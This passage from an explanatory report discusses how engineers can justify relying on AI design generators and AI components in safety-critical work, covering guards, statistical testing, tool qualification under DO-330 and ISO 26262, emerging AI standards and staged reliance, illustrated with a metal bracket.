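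A team may also use a language model to write the hazard analysis or the safety case. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Rob Alexander (2026), a safety researcher at the University of York, warns against judging such documents by how they look. He argues that the value of a hazard analysis is what engineers learn about the system while doing it. The finished list is a by-product, and reading it doesn't reveal how much they learned.

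An AI-written analysis of the bracket could be long, tidy and even correct without improving the team's understanding of how mechanics fit the part. Alexander thinks AI may still help but recommends great caution. It is safer for the engineers to do their own analysis first and then ask a language model what they missed.

### Guards or statistics

Experts disagree about how much weight a safety case should give to evidence about the AI itself. Bloomfield and Rushby favour what they call the dependability perspective. They argue that engineers should design the system so that its safety depends as little as possible on the learned model, because nobody fully understands such a model.

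One recommendation is to use guards, which are simpler components that check what the AI does and step in if necessary. For example, a conventional navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area. If a guard isn't possible, engineers can sometimes change the task. For instance, putting a driverless shuttle bus on its own track removes the need for a sophisticated AI system to detect other traffic.

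A guard that uses AI is harder to trust, but it can still be one of several layers. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to a nuclear plant, where a limitation system keeps the reactor within a safe range and a separate, highly assured system shuts the reactor down if the limitation system fails. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns less frequent, but the plant's safety does not depend on it. In the bracket process, the AI inspector is like the limitation system, and the geometry checks and final engineering analysis are like the shutdown system.

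The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to give the AI component some credit for how its developers trained, tested and restricted it. Dietterich argues for this approach. Because a learned component has no complete specification apart from its data, he proposes that engineers deliberately collect data on difficult cases, look for regions where the component behaves badly, and then estimate the probability of harm.

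The last step uses importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the tests and then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. In one of Dietterich's examples, a system that detects runways failed in 0.6% of random tests. A targeted search raised the failure rate to 57.2%, and the corrected estimate was 0.58%. Dietterich concludes that such tools let engineers fit machine learning into ordinary safety engineering, although no single method is enough.

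The two sides are closer than they may seem. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both approaches and describe a spectrum between them. They also admit that a driverless car is hard to guard without AI, because a guard that has to locate pedestrians needs AI to detect them. The National Academies want learned components to report calibrated uncertainties, but conclude that current components still fall short of safety-critical standards.

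Bloomfield and Rushby disagree with Dietterich mainly about very rare failures. They doubt that tests of an AI component can ever justify claiming a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Dietterich's method needs far fewer tests, but its estimate depends on a simulation and a model of normal operation, either of which could be wrong.

Guards are easier to provide for brackets than for cars. A program can read the exact position of every rib from the design file, so the guard doesn't need AI perception. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is therefore better for deciding which brackets to accept. But a guard enforces only the rules someone has written. For unanticipated failures, the team must rely on statistics from random full analyses and trial assemblies, even though these alone are too weak to justify accepting a bracket.

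### What the rules ask of design tools

Safety standards already address whether to rely on ordinary software tools. DO-330 covers tools used to produce or check aircraft software. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains the two main types. A development tool, such as a code generator, can put an error into the software, while a verification tool can only fail to detect one.

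A company that relies on either tool without fully verifying its output has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable for that use. According to *ESBMC* (2026), qualification requires a description of what the tool should do and its limits, a plan for verifying it, a process for reporting faults, and controls that ensure everyone uses the qualified version.

ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, classifies a tool by whether it could cause or miss an error that affects safety and, if so, how likely someone is to prevent or catch that error. A tool that can't affect safety, or whose errors someone will almost certainly catch, gets tool confidence level 1 and needs no qualification. If the chance of catching an error is moderate, the tool gets level 2, and if it is low, level 3. Levels 2 and 3 require evidence such as tests of the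 tool or a record of successful use.

Neither standard was written for a metal bracket, though both would matter if the generator wrote control code. Their reasoning is useful for either kind of design. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applied it to AI in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. The agency wrote that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but that otherwise the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

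This makes sense because a correct design is correct however someone produced it. If a verifier catches every bad design, an unreliable generator wastes time but does no harm. The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The verification covers every property that matters for safety.
- It covers every design, not just a sample.
- Its mistakes are independent of the generator's.
- The verification itself works.

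The first assumption is the hardest to meet. When a tool turns a precise model into code, engineers can compare the code with the model, but a bracket has no complete specification to compare it with. A team can therefore say it has verified the brackets against its list of requirements, but it shouldn't treat that as full verification.

Under the fourth assumption, the team relies more on its checks than on the generator. If nobody qualifies the generator, the team needs better evidence about its geometry checks and solvers, because established software also has faults. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) cites research that found 11 new bugs in code generation for Simulink, a widely used program for designing control systems.

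### Where the standards stand in late 2026

Most of the new work is about AI inside a vehicle or aircraft. The main example in aviation is ED-324, also called ARP6983, which covers aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, its committee, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025), planned to publish it in June 2026. By that June, ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, listed the planned date as the end of 2026. Tan still described ED-324 as a draft in October.

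EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026, it released a further draft of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. Its plans for 2024 to 2027 also include separate work on AI-based tools, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, an agency representative.

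The standard that comes closest to covering generated designs is ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI. According to ISO, its first part will set requirements for using AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. ELISA reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. The 2024 technical report on the same subject also covers AI design tools, but it describes methods without setting requirements.

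ISO is also revising ISO 26262. Omnex (2026), a consultancy, expects the third edition in the second quarter of 2028 and lists machine learning validation among the gaps the committees still need to address. Until these documents appear, companies have to justify using a generative design tool mainly under the older rules.

Slow standards are a wider problem. For *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation. They concluded that general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure is likely to create risks that current assurance methods do not cover, and called for monitoring of its effects after deployment.

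### Relying on it in stages

The company can rely on the generator a little at first and more as evidence builds up. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this approach for conventional systems and call it bootstrapping. An aircraft system may need to run for a billion hours over the life of a fleet, but perhaps only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few copies are in service. If engineers are already 95% sure that the system has no dangerous faults, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure can support a claim that it will be safe over those 100,000 hours. Failure-free operation in the first year then supports a claim about the second, and so on.

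Bloomfield and Rushby caution that this may not work for AI components, because nobody can justify the initial 95%. It is more suitable for a finished bracket that engineers have analysed by conventional methods. Even then, it doesn't cover fatigue, because a part that weakens with age can fail after many years without trouble.

The bracket company could begin by using the generator only for ideas and running a full analysis, a trial assembly and a load test on every design it plans to build. After a year, it might replace some of the load tests with simulations for familiar kinds of order. It should set the conditions for each such step in advance, such as a maximum estimated share of unseen failures, a minimum detection rate for planted faults and no unexplained field reports. A single success, such as the AI Engineer's certificate for its floating foundation, is not enough to justify relying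 more on the generator.

The company also needs a rule for what to do if a dangerous bracket gets through every check and review. It should withdraw that design, search the logs for similar ones, and return to full analysis and testing of every new bracket until the team knows which claim in the safety case was wrong.
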